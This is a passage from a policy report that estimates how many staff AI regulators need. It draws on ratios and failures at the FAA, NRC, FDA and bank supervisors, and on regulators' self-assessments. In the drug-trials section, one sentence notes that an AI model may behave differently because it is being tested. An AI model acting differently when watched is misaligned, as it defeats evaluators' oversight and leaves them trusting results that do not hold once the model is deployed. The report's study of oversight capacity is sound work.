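The FAA had delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing early in the project and almost nine-tenths by November 2016, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change.

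In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the MAX's certification. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate. The panel did not conclude that the FAA had delegated too much, and it considered that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. It also heard of undue pressure on Boeing employees acting for the FAA. It recommended that the FAA review whether the Boeing office had enough experienced engineers for the amount of work Boeing was doing.

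A larger staff would not necessarily have caught the fault in MCAS. Boeing had presented it as a modification of an existing system, and extra engineers given the same incomplete description might have approved it too. More engineers would have helped if they had had time to ask what had changed since the first assessment. In February 2021 the inspector general found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office still struggled to balance their own certification work with overseeing Boeing's, and that Boeing's delegates were not independent enough.

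Staffing ratios also don't show whether managers support their inspectors, and adding inspectors does little good if managers overrule them. Grassley (2024), a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley to the head of the FAA, quotes an earlier finding that FAA managers were in many cases "reluctant" to listen to inspectors and support the enforcement they requested.

Congress changed the rules on delegation in 2020. The FAA has since revised its procedures to oversee individual ODA members more closely and to deal with companies that interfere with their work.

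### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. According to KGW, investigators found that workers at Boeing's Renton factory had left off the bolts meant to hold it. Manufacturing inspectors are responsible for production faults like this one, while engineers should catch design faults like MCAS during certification.

In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes ineffective and made 16 recommendations. The FAA had completed more audits of Boeing than its rules required, but the audits were too narrow to find important discrepancies. AIN (2024) reported that the FAA did not use data to decide where to send its auditors. The FAA also did not require auditors to review "first article inspections", in which a manufacturer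 checks that a newly made part matches the approved design. Shepardson's *US says FAA oversight of Boeing production 'not effective'* (2024) reported that the FAA lacked an effective system for overseeing Boeing's individual factories. Hiring more people to do the same audits would have improved the staffing ratio without fixing these problems.

The FAA responded to the accident by capping 737 MAX production and putting more inspectors in Boeing's factories. It has since changed how it models risk when production is rising, and is testing new audit procedures in response to the inspector general. But in September 2024, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that Boeing personnel still felt pressure to put speed ahead of quality.

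Recruitment has gone less well. The administration asked for 91 more positions to oversee production and maintenance in 2026, according to AIN's *AIA Endorses FAA Funding FY2026 Proposal* (2025). Broderick, in *FAA Seeks Slight Funding Boost For Modernization And Safety*, reported that the 2027 request adds positions for inspecting Boeing and other manufacturers. But in fiscal 2025 the FAA hired 338 safety inspectors of all kinds and lost 424, and it hired 60 engineers and lost 91. Under its workforce plan, the number of large-aircraft manufacturing inspectors falls from 57 to 53 in 2026, while the number for other manufacturers rises from 194 to 223. Finding replacements is slow because the jobs require long experience, and new safety staff are 46 years old on average.

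### Applying the ratios to AI

The Institute for Security and Technology's count of about five frontier developers makes it easy to see what each ratio would imply.

| Staff counted | Ratio | Staff for five AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, whole agency | 29.5 per reactor | 147 |
| NRC, operating-reactor programme | 14.5 per reactor | 73 |
| NRC, oversight of operating reactors | 5.1 per reactor | 26 |
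| NRC, resident inspectors | 2 per plant | 10 |
| FAA, safety engineers | 0.55 per manufacturer | 3 |
| FAA, manufacturing inspectors | 0.19 per manufacturer | 1 |

The AI Office's two enforcement units have 71 people. They would need about twice as many by the ratio in the first row, and one person by the ratio in the last. None of the rows is a credible target, because an AI developer with thousands of employees and several models is not equivalent to a reactor or to an average maker of aircraft parts. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares auditing across high-risk industries, concludes that auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US could take hundreds of public employees, as it does in nuclear safety.

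Frontier AI has few developers, which makes it more like nuclear power than aviation. A government can afford to place two people, or even ten, at each of five companies, as the SAFE AI Act's plan for embedded evaluators assumes, but it could not do the same at 1,312 manufacturers.

Frontier AI lacks the stability that lets the NRC inspect reactors with so few people. Most American reactors have run for decades, and the NRC's staff assumed two resident inspectors only for the present fleet of large reactors, leaving the number for advanced designs undecided. For 2027 the NRC has requested 49 FTE to review seven construction permits for advanced reactors and 15 to review a single small-reactor design. That is seven to 15 people per application, compared with about three to inspect each operating reactor, and a review often runs into a second year. The earlier AI example allowed 24 person-weeks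 per model, or about half a person for a year. AI developers release models far more often than utilities propose reactors, so a regulator could not assign as many people to each one, but half a person seems low compared with seven to 15.

Nuclear inspectors can also work from settled procedures and a long record of failures. The Council on Foreign Relations holds that frontier AI assessment has no settled science, which implies that an AI regulator would need more researchers than either ratio allows for. Without a record of AI incidents comparable to the NRC's 25 years of shutdown data, a country would also have little basis for deciding which inspections it could safely drop.

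AI developers run most of the tests on their own models, which is already a loose form of delegation. Their testers work only for the developer, whereas the FAA authorises its delegates and can take their work back. After the MAX crashes, the FAA's own inspectors began issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, and the FAA returned part of that job to Boeing only in September 2025. An AI regulator that relied on developers' tests would need enough testers of its own in reserve to take over in the same way, and they would have little to do in years when nothing went wrong.

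## Staffing ratios in medicines and banking

Drug regulators also rely on tests that companies run on their own products, but they have much more control over those tests than AI evaluators do. Bank supervisors keep permanent teams at companies far larger than any independent AI developer.

### Staff and money for drug review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell in America. According to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, its drug-review programme had the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff (FTE) that year and cost $1.76 billion. Fees from drug companies covered 77% of the cost and taxpayers covered the rest. Companies filed 157 original applications that year, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. That works out at 33 FTE and $11.2 million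 per application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has slightly fewer staff per reactor.

But most of those people are not reviewing new applications. A review takes an average of 7,849 hours for a novel product and 2,922 hours for other products. At those averages, the year's 157 applications would need about 830,000 hours, or 470 people working 1,760 hours each, which is less than a tenth of the programme's staff. Much of the other work concerns drugs already in trials or on sale. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA received about 3,450 requests to change how a drug is made. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) also lists nearly 12,000 active trial programmes and about 5,000 meetings with companies in 2024.

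Hours per review is the better figure to use for AI. Reviewing a novel drug takes about four and a half person-years, roughly eight times the 24 person-weeks per model in the earlier AI example. At the FDA's rate, reviewing 12 model releases a year would require 54 people instead of 6.5.

The FDA also spends little compared with the drug industry's research budget. Members of PhRMA, the main American trade group, have reported spending about $100 billion a year on research in recent years, or $57 for every dollar the FDA spends on drug review. The equivalent figures for OpenAI alone were $150 for every dollar at AISI and $1,340 for every dollar at CAISI. The PhRMA total includes research outside America but leaves out many small biotechnology companies.

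### Why a small regulator can judge the evidence

Since 1962, American law has required companies to show through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug works. The FDA can therefore refuse approval without proving that the drug does not work.

The FDA is involved long before a company applies for a drug's approval. A company has to submit its plans before it tests a new drug on people, and the FDA can put the trial on hold. The company can also ask the FDA to assess a trial's design in advance, which the FDA did 133 times in fiscal year 2025. The company then runs the trial and hands over the data, usually including records for individual patients, so that FDA statisticians can redo the analysis. Inspectors can visit the clinics to check that the records are genuine. If an application is too incomplete to review, the FDA refuses to file it.

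Because of these rules, checking a trial takes much less work than running one. A large trial can involve thousands of patients over several years, and the FDA does not have to repeat it. The company fixes the main measure of success beforehand, so it cannot easily try 20 measures and report the best one. An AI regulator could save work in the same way by approving the design of a dangerous-capability test before the developer ran it, then demanding the full logs. The EU's code of practice leaves test design largely to the developer.

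Drug trials can miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. The FDA therefore needs staff to monitor drugs after approval, and an AI regulator would need staff to monitor released models. AI evaluators have a further problem, since a model, unlike a drug, can behave differently because it is being tested.

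### The capacity planning adjustment

The FDA uses a formula called the capacity planning adjustment to convert expected workload into staff and funding needs. It first used the current version to set fees for fiscal year 2021, after agreeing on the process with the industry. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) shows the full four-step calculation for fiscal year 2025.

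1. Forecast the workload. Statistical models predict how many submissions of each kind will arrive. For 2025 they predicted that the drug centre would receive 133 original applications, down from 145 in 2023, but hold 3,783 meetings with companies, up from 3,570.
2. Convert the workload into staff. The FDA uses employees' time reports to estimate how much work each kind of submission requires, then compares the total with the staff time available for review. Available time includes some of the people it expects to hire before the year starts.
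3. Let managers adjust the gap. They ask whether the agency could really hire the extra people that year, and whether other money already covers the posts.
4. Multiply the remaining posts by the full cost of an employee, and add the result to the revenue that fees have to raise.

In simplified form, if the FDA expects *v*ᵢ submissions of type *i*, each takes *h*ᵢ hours, and an employee has *H* hours a year for review, the staff needed are

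*N* = (*v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*h*ₙ) / *H*

If the available capacity is *K*, managers remove *M* posts from the gap, and each post costs *c*, the adjustment is

(*N* − *K* − *M*) × *c*

The FDA does this separately for its drug centre and its biologics centre, which handles vaccines and gene therapies, among other products.

| Fiscal year 2025 | Drug centre | Biologics centre |
|---|---|---|
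| Staff needed for direct review (*N*) | 2,078 | 507 |
| Staff available (*K*) | 2,055 | 492 |
| Gap | 23 | 15 |
| Posts after managers' adjustment | 4 | 0 |
| Cost per post (*c*) | $380,675 | $372,270 |
| Added to fee revenue | $1,522,700 | $0 |

Most of the difference came from managers' adjustments. At the biologics centre, 12 of the 15 missing posts overlapped with jobs that the fee agreement already funded. At the drug centre, managers kept four posts because work on rare diseases was growing unusually fast. In 2023, managers had cut that centre's gap from 151 to 27, partly because some earlier forecasts had been too high. The final number is therefore how many extra people the FDA thought it could use and needed new fees to pay for. The gap before managers adjust it is a better measure of missing capacity.

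Like the FAA's staffing targets, the formula relies on past working hours, so it can carry past understaffing forward. It works best where tasks change slowly. An AI evaluator could start recording hours per test now, but last year's hours may poorly predict the hours needed to test agents that work for days at a time.

A regulator can estimate its staffing needs correctly and still not hire enough staff. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the drug centre had filled one of its four new posts.

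### The staff losses of 2025

The Trump administration cut the FDA's workforce sharply in 2025. In that fiscal year, the drug centre lost a net 1,093 employees, leaving 4,951, and the biologics centre lost a net 224, leaving 1,149 (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). Together, the two centres lost about 18% of their staff. The headline figure in Gingery (2026), *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*, is similar.

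The programme's FTE figure instead rose by 3%, from 5,001 to 5,153, so anyone who used FTE alone to track capacity would have concluded that the FDA grew. FTE adds up paid hours over the whole year, and more than two thirds of the net losses came in the last three months. Approved leave also counts as time worked, so the total may include people on administrative leave awaiting dismissal.

The capacity planning adjustment also did not account for the losses. The FDA ran its models for 2026 in the autumn of 2024, before the cuts, and set the adjustment at zero the following July. It said the fees it already expected could pay for any staff it added. The FDA had money available, with unspent fees rising from $297 million to $414 million during fiscal year 2025, but it made only 24 hires towards the posts promised in its fee agreement, compared with 100 the year before. The FDA's *PDUFA and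 BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates* shows that the biologics centre had filled eight of its 29 posts for 2025 by the end of December, the same number as in September.

The effect on review times was small at first. The FDA aims to complete 90% of each type of review on time. It met all ten of these goals for applications received in fiscal year 2024 and, according to preliminary figures, eight of ten for 2025. It missed each of the other two because one review out of six or seven was late. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, had told senators "the trains are running on time".

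Other analyses disagree about whether the FDA has been missing more of its review deadlines. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* summarises an analysis of the 53 novel drugs approved that year, which found that reviewers had met nearly all their deadlines. *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) reached the same conclusion about novel products. But *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reported an estimate by the investment bank RBC Capital Markets that the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter, up from an average of 4%. The approval rate also fell, from about 87% to 73%. A study of approved drugs leaves out any drug whose review is late and still unfinished, so it can understate how common delays are. RBC's figures cover only one quarter, in which a few decisions can change the percentages a lot.

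It was also too early to see the full effect. A review of a novel drug usually takes eight or 12 months from submission, so many of the people who left in the summer of 2025 had already done much of the work on that year's decisions. Inspections may suffer for longer, because GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimates that new food and drug inspectors can take two to three years to train. Deadlines also measure only speed, and a short-staffed team can meet them by checking less. The resulting mistakes might not appear until years after approval.

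### Examiners at large banks

Three federal agencies share most bank supervision in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent companies of banks and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks it insures.

Examiners normally visit a small bank every 12 or 18 months, while a large bank has a dedicated team all year. The team's lead examiner plans inspections on topics such as lending, cash reserves or computer security, and brings in specialists for each. The Federal Reserve groups banks by size and runs a national programme for the largest, which lets examiners compare how several banks handle the same risk. Regulators could likewise judge one AI developer's risk report more easily if they could compare it with those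 of four other developers.

In 2023 the OCC had about 3,500 employees for roughly 1,100 banks with $16 trillion in assets. That is about three employees per bank, or one for every $4.6 billion. If each employee works 1,760 hours a year, the OCC has 385 staff hours a year per billion dollars of assets.

The largest banks get much less examiner time for their size. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, which had $2.3 trillion in assets and some 260,000 employees. That was about one examiner for every $35 billion and 4,000 employees, or 50 hours per billion dollars. Some of this difference is efficient. The economists Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend studied the hours worked by Federal Reserve supervisors and found large economies of scale, so a bank ten times larger does not need ten times the hours.

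The 65 examiners still missed a serious problem. That year, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades run from its London office. Senate investigators later found that the bank had omitted data on the trades from some of its reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had not followed up on the missing data or other warning signs.

For AI, the number of staff needed again depends on whether the ratio is set per company or per employee. A team of 65 at each of five frontier developers would require 325 people, more than AISI's entire staff. One examiner per 4,000 employees would give OpenAI only two, even at its planned headcount of 8,000. The first figure is closer to what a regulator would need, because headcount includes salespeople and others who don't affect how dangerous a model is.

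### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, of how it had supervised the bank.

The review found that supervision had not kept up with the industry. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%, so assets per supervisor rose by about 41%. Silicon Valley Bank grew much faster, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. In 2021 it became large enough to move into a group with a larger supervisory team and stricter standards, but the handover was slow, and supervisors did not issue their first ratings under the new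 system until August 2022.

Yet the supervisors had seen many of the problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021, supervisors issued six findings about how the bank planned for a shortage of cash, but still rated its handling of that risk satisfactory. In several examinations, they noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk, but they didn't issue a finding until November 2022. They also began preparing an agreement committing the bank to fix its problems, but had not delivered it when the bank collapsed.

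Barr's review attributed the delays partly to a change in policy after 2018. Supervisors described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. More examiners working under the same policy would probably have produced more findings, but the bank might not have fixed them. The review also blamed the bank's own managers and weaker rules for banks of its size, so it doesn't show that faster supervision would have saved the bank.

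The failure of Signature Bank two days later is better evidence that vacancies matter. The FDIC's review found that an average of 40% of large-bank examiner posts in its New York office had been vacant or filled by temporary staff since 2020, and that the shortage had affected the timeliness and quality of its examinations. A useful staffing measure for AI would therefore report vacancies alongside the number of open findings and how long each has been open.

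In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told staff that it would cut the supervision division at its Washington headquarters by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026.

### Fees per application and levies by size

The FDA charges companies for each application and for each approved product they sell. For fiscal year 2027, FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists charges of $4.6 million for an application with clinical data and $416,857 a year for each product. The OCC charges banks twice a year based on their assets. The rate on each additional dollar falls as a bank's assets grow, and the OCC adds a surcharge for banks in poor condition.

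Income from application fees rises with the number of applications, but it is volatile. The FDA's application fee income fell 25% short of its estimate in fiscal year 2024. Its total fee income was almost exactly on target, because the law requires it to raise only 20% from applications and 80% from the more stable product fees. Levies based on company size are even steadier, but they do not follow workload closely. A bank can become riskier without growing, and a small AI company with little revenue could release a dangerous model. A fee for each model might also encourage developers to present a new model as an update to an old one.

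Critics of both systems argue that a regulator will be lenient towards the companies that fund it. In banking, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, supplied 12% to 15% of the income of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Lenders could also switch regulators by changing their charter, which gave the office a reason to please them. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

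Drug companies cannot choose a different American regulator, but they can influence the FDA by negotiating its performance goals with it every five years. Most of those goals concern speed. If Congress does not renew the fee law before it expires in September 2027, the agency can no longer collect the fees. BIO (2026), a trade group for biotechnology companies, points out that in past rounds layoff notices were prepared for thousands of reviewers because the deadline was approaching. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before their review deadlines had more safety problems later, although FDA researchers disputed the data.

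How much leverage a fee gives the company paying it depends on how the fee is designed. The FDA pools its fees and gives no refund if it does not approve an application after a full review. Paying does not guarantee approval. Preliminary figures show that the FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed in fiscal year 2024 in the first round of review. The agency must also spend a minimum amount of public money on drug review, $288 million in 2025, before it can use the fees. Tax funding has its own risks, because it makes a regulator depend on politicians. The administration cut the FDA's staff in 2025 while companies were still paying for reviewers.

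A levy would cost frontier developers very little. Split equally among five companies, IFP's $84 million budget for CAISI would come to about $17 million each, or 0.07% of OpenAI's annualized March 2026 revenue. But each company would then supply a fifth of the regulator's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual ever supplied to its regulator. Congress could reduce that dependence by requiring a minimum public contribution, as it does for the FDA.

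## Surveys and self-assessments by regulators

Surveys and self-assessments are one way to find out what a staffing ratio cannot show, such as whether a regulator's staff would spot a flaw in a company's tests. They are cheap and can cover leadership, tools and specific skills, which rarely appear in public records. But respondents have an interest in the result, and some know too little about AI to judge what they lack.

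### How a self-assessment works

A self-assessment needs a list of the capabilities a regulator needs, a description of each level of ability, a choice of who will answer, and a rule for combining the answers. Australia's Department of Finance has published a detailed example for regulators of every kind, the *Regulator Maturity Model and Self-Assessment tool*. Using it is voluntary, and the department recommends doing so every two years. The department's *About the Regulator Maturity Self-Assessment tool* explains the steps, which can take up to six weeks. The tool covers 12 areas of capability and has four levels of maturity. Staff choose an answer to each question from a list, and each answer corresponds to a level. They then give each area the level "where most of the results align".

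In the department's worked example, a regulator answers five questions about how it improves its own work. Four answers are rated "embedded" and one "developing", so the overall rating is "embedded". That rating hides the lower answer, which is about identifying capacity needs and opportunities for innovation and is probably the most relevant of the five for a technology as new as AI.

Other rules would give different results. If "developing" counts as 2 and "embedded" as 3, the most common answer is 3, the average is 2.8 and the minimum is 2. As with the parts of technical capacity, an average is appropriate when strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another, and the minimum is appropriate when every capability is essential.

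Australian regulators can also choose "does not apply/unable to answer/assess". This option combines questions that do not apply to a regulator with questions it cannot answer, even though a regulator that cannot tell whether it has a skill quite possibly lacks it.

### The Alan Turing Institute's 2022 study

The British government's Office for AI commissioned the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 study of how ready the country's regulators were for AI. The researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. They also wanted to build a survey that could track every regulator in the country, but according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, no complete list of regulators existed, so they had to compile their own. It ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which regulates horseshoers. A complete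 list is needed to calculate what share of regulators is ready for AI.

The interviews revealed gaps at three levels. Across the regulatory system, regulators did not coordinate enough and had no shared vocabulary for AI. Within organisations, they struggled to acquire, share and use new knowledge about AI, which the researchers called a lack of "absorptive capacity". Individual staff, including leaders, lacked knowledge and skills. Organisational problems came up most often, and interviewees largely blamed weak senior leadership. If they were right, hiring more engineers would do little by itself.

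The study recommended a shared hub to pool expertise, train staff and build tools for all regulators. The hub would be based at a politically independent centre of excellence in AI, a description that fits the Turing Institute. The institute therefore stood to gain from finding a shared shortage, though this does not discredit the interviews. The study produced descriptions rather than scores, so it cannot be used to rank regulators or to tell whether they have improved since.

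### The Turing Institute's self-assessment tool

The AI Standards Hub later reported that the institute was turning this work into a self-assessment for regulators. *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* consists of a report that explains the concepts and a spreadsheet that regulators fill in. The framework follows the regulatory lifecycle, which it divides into stages and activities. Regulators can choose among three levels of detail:

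- The Summary Assessment gives an overview of the whole organisation.
- The Regulatory Stage Assessment looks at the stages of the regulator's work.
- The Regulatory Activity Assessment looks at particular activities, and is the most detailed.

The levels suit people in different roles. A chief executive might want only the overview, while the head of an inspection team would learn more from rating individual activities. The tool is meant to help regulators discuss their gaps and how to close them, so it is more useful for planning than for comparing regulators.

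An invented example shows how a regulator might rate one activity. Suppose a financial regulator wants to know how well it can test whether a lender's AI model discriminates unlawfully when it approves loans. It uses this scale:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody on the staff can follow the lender's own test report |
| 1 | Staff can follow the report and question its conclusions |
| 2 | Staff can rerun the lender's tests and find errors |
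| 3 | Staff can design their own tests, and have run one in the past year |

The head of supervision chooses level 3 because the regulator has tested a lender's model before. The regulator's only data scientist chooses level 1 because a contractor ran that test 18 months ago and has since left. The records support the data scientist. The regulator expects to examine six lenders next year and decides that this requires level 2, so it has a gap of one level. It plans to train two analysts and to ask its lawyers whether it can demand the lenders' data.

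The regulator could easily have missed this gap with a less detailed assessment. If it had given its inspection work a single rating, that rating might have been a 3 because its inspectors of ordinary lending were experienced.

### What British regulators have reported

In 2020, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British government on ethics, asked regulators how they were adapting their practices for AI. It asked for an update in July 2023, as its *AI and Public Standards* (2023) explains, and later published the replies. Its chair, Lord Evans, sent regulators a form that asked for the respondent's name and role, which is useful because a policy officer and a data scientist may judge the same regulator differently. But the question assumes that regulators are adapting, and a regulator can truthfully reply with a list of working groups and training courses without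 showing that it could check an AI system.

In 2024, the UK government asked regulators to compare their current capability with what they thought they needed, and to explain how they were acquiring the right structures and skills (*Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI*, 2024). Data Protection Report (2024), a legal blog, lists 13 regulators that received the request. The trade group techUK counted 12 that had published their plans by the 30 April deadline.

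This comparison uses the sufficiency standard, but each regulator decided for itself what it needed. An ambitious regulator could therefore report a larger gap than a complacent one with fewer skills.

The government's next request did not repeat the question about regulators' own ability to oversee AI. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, the ministers Kendall and Kyle (2026) asked for plans to help companies adopt AI, for example by publishing guidance or making approvals easier for products that change often. They also asked for annual reports on innovation and growth. The UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) lists 19 recipients. Only nine of them were among the 13 asked in 2024, or ten counting the Prudential Regulation Authority as part of the Bank of England. The regulators of communications, nuclear power and equality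 were no longer on the list.

Some replies still mention capability. The rail regulator's reply, ORR (2026), describes new data systems, staff training and trials of AI tools, but these concern its ability to use AI in its own work. The data protection regulator's reply, ICO (2026), covers progress on its strategy for AI and biometrics and its plans for the next year. This information cannot show whether the gaps regulators reported in 2024 have narrowed.

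### Using AI and regulating it

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) is based on a survey, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, of 130 central banks and other financial regulators, 352 financial companies and 146 companies that sell them AI.

About 20% of the regulators said they had reached one of the two most advanced stages of adopting AI, compared with 40% of financial companies. Only 2% of regulators were at the highest stage, compared with 14% of companies. The question was about how widely they use AI, so the results don't show that regulators are half as capable as the companies they oversee. For example, a regulator could use AI to sort complaints and still be unable to test a bank's trading model.

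The samples also differ. Only two of the 130 regulators operate in North America, compared with 56 of the 352 financial companies. Participation was voluntary, and the researchers warn that organisations more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond.

In the survey, 70 of the 130 regulators, or 54%, said insufficient technical expertise made it hard to monitor AI in finance. The share was 62% in emerging and developing economies and 41% in advanced ones. Twenty-two regulators, or 17%, reported no major constraints.

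The researchers also asked what data regulators collect, which is easier to verify than how capable they feel. About 120 regulators answered. Of these, 24% collected data on how far companies had adopted AI, and 43% did not and had no plans to within two years. Half of the regulators surveyed about risks ranked algorithmic bias among their top concerns, but only 5% collected data on discrimination or other systemic bias.

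The Turing Institute's interviewees saw a link between a regulator's use of AI and its ability to oversee AI, and staff who use AI every day do learn some of its weaknesses. The Cambridge researchers go further and argue that regulators need their own AI agents to keep up with autonomous systems in finance. However, buying a chatbot is weak evidence of expertise because, as the researchers also point out, ready-made generative AI products require little or no engineering skill.

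The survey can't show whether using AI improves regulators' expertise. Regulators in advanced economies were more likely to be at an advanced stage of adoption (33%, against 10% elsewhere) and less likely to report a lack of expertise. But they also tend to have more money, which could explain both. A better test would compare regulators with similar budgets to see whether those that use AI more find more faults in companies' systems.

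The following table shows which evidence bears on the ability to regulate AI.

| Evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The Alan Turing Institute's interviews | Readiness to regulate AI and readiness to use it |
| Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2023 letter | What regulators say they are doing about AI |
| British regulators' 2024 statements | Ability to regulate AI, against each regulator's own requirements |
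| ORR's account of its internal systems in 2026 | Use of AI |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, stages of adoption | Use of AI |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, obstacles to monitoring | Perceived ability to oversee AI |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, data collection | Oversight activity |

Almost all of this evidence concerns regulators of companies that use AI. It is of little help in judging whether AISI, CAISI or the AI Office can check the developers of frontier models, which requires different skills.

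### Article 70 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes self-assessment a legal duty. Member states must give their national authorities enough money, equipment and staff. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70* lists the expertise that staff must have between them, including AI technologies, data and computing, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, and health and safety. States must review these needs every year. They also had to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025, and must do so again every two years, describing their authorities' money and staff and assessing whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the information to the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, for discussion and possible recommendations.

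No member state appears to have published its 2025 report, though some may have reported privately. The Commission does not appear to have published a summary. Article 70 requires states to publish contact details for their authorities, but not the resource reports.

Many of the first reports would have had little to describe in any case, because a state can hardly assess the staff of an authority it has not chosen. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the deadline, most states were behind schedule in choosing their authorities. The 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the reporting dates, so the next reports are due by 2 August 2027.

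Article 70 also gives states a reason to report that their resources are adequate, because the law requires adequate resources and a state that reports a shortage admits to breaking it. The authorities themselves might be more candid, since admitting a shortage could help them get more money, but the duty to report falls on the state. The law does not define "adequate" numerically, so two states with the same staff and workload could reach opposite conclusions. The reports would be more useful if states had to publish how many specialists they had in each required field, how many posts were vacant and how many cases they expected to handle.

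### Why self-reports mislead

A regulator's answers depend partly on who will read them. It has a reason to emphasise what it lacks if it hopes for a larger budget, and to sound prepared if ministers or companies are losing confidence in it. British regulators faced both pressures in 2024. Admitting a gap might have won them a share of the new £10 million for AI, but the companies they regulate could also read the admission.

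Confidentiality removes only some of these pressures. Australia's Department of Finance promises not to share identified results with other departments or regulators, but a senior official must approve them before the department sees them. The department also uses the results to find gaps that may need more support, which could encourage regulators to report more gaps. These biases can raise or lower scores, so readers cannot correct for them by reducing every score.

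Staff may also sincerely overrate their own skills. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning published experiments in which people took tests of logic, grammar and humour and then guessed how well they had done. Those in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at about the 62nd. Critics have since argued that part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because people with very low scores have more room to overestimate than to underestimate. Even so, someone who has never tested an AI model is unlikely to know all the ways a test can go wrong.

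Self-assessments are a particular problem for tracking progress because a regulator's standards can change as it gains expertise. A regulator with no AI specialists might rate its testing ability at 3 out of 4. If it then hires two specialists, they might notice what it has been missing and lower the rating to 2, even though their arrival has increased its capacity. Researchers who evaluate training courses call this response shift, and one remedy is to ask people afterwards to rate their earlier ability again by their new standards.

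### Making the answers more reliable

The simplest way to improve self-assessments is to require evidence. The Department of Finance suggests that regulators record what they do, how they do it and how often. For AI, the evidence could be a list of the last three models that staff tested, with the dates, the testers' names and the faults they found. A regulator that has never tested a model would then find it hard to claim the highest rating. Requiring evidence favours regulators that are good at paperwork, though, and could underrate a new one that has capable staff but no record.

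Managers and technical staff could also answer separately. In the invented lending example, the separate scores of 3 and 1 were more informative than an agreed score of 2 would have been. Publishing the range of answers would keep that disagreement visible.

Another remedy is to have respondents rate short descriptions of the same fictional regulators, called anchoring vignettes, as well as their own agency. In 2004, Gary King and colleagues used vignettes to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents gave themselves higher ratings, but they also rated the fictional people more generously, and the ranking reversed once the researchers corrected for this. If two regulators both rate themselves 3, but one gives the fictional regulator a 2 and the other gives it a 4, the first sees itself as better than the example and the second as worse.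 Vignettes correct for differences in how people use a scale, but not for deliberate exaggeration or for skills that people wrongly believe they have.

An outside expert could test a regulator's staff by writing a realistic risk report for a fictional AI model, planting known faults in it, and counting how many the staff find. The report should also include sound evidence, so that people who object to everything don't get full marks. If staff find four of ten faults, the best estimate of their detection rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. With 100 faults and the same detection rate, the interval narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. A short test can therefore identify a team that finds almost nothing, but it cannot reliably separate an average team from a good one. The faults also have to resemble those in real reports, which is difficult when the science of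 testing AI is unsettled.

Outsiders can also do the scoring. The Department of Finance advises regulators to involve colleagues from elsewhere to avoid "positivity bias", but it lets the regulator choose them. The Department for Business and Trade (2026) went further in July by launching an expert-led review of the skills that Ofgem, the British energy regulator, will need, including to respond to AI. The department, not Ofgem, controls that review, and it may have its own views on how much regulation it wants. Audit offices usually have more independence and the power to demand a regulator's records.

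## Outside audits of regulators' capacity

Unlike a regulator assessing itself, an outside auditor compares the regulator's records with a stated standard, publishes the findings with the regulator's reply, and later checks what has changed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this for the US Congress, the National Audit Office (NAO) for the British Parliament, and the European Court of Auditors for the EU.

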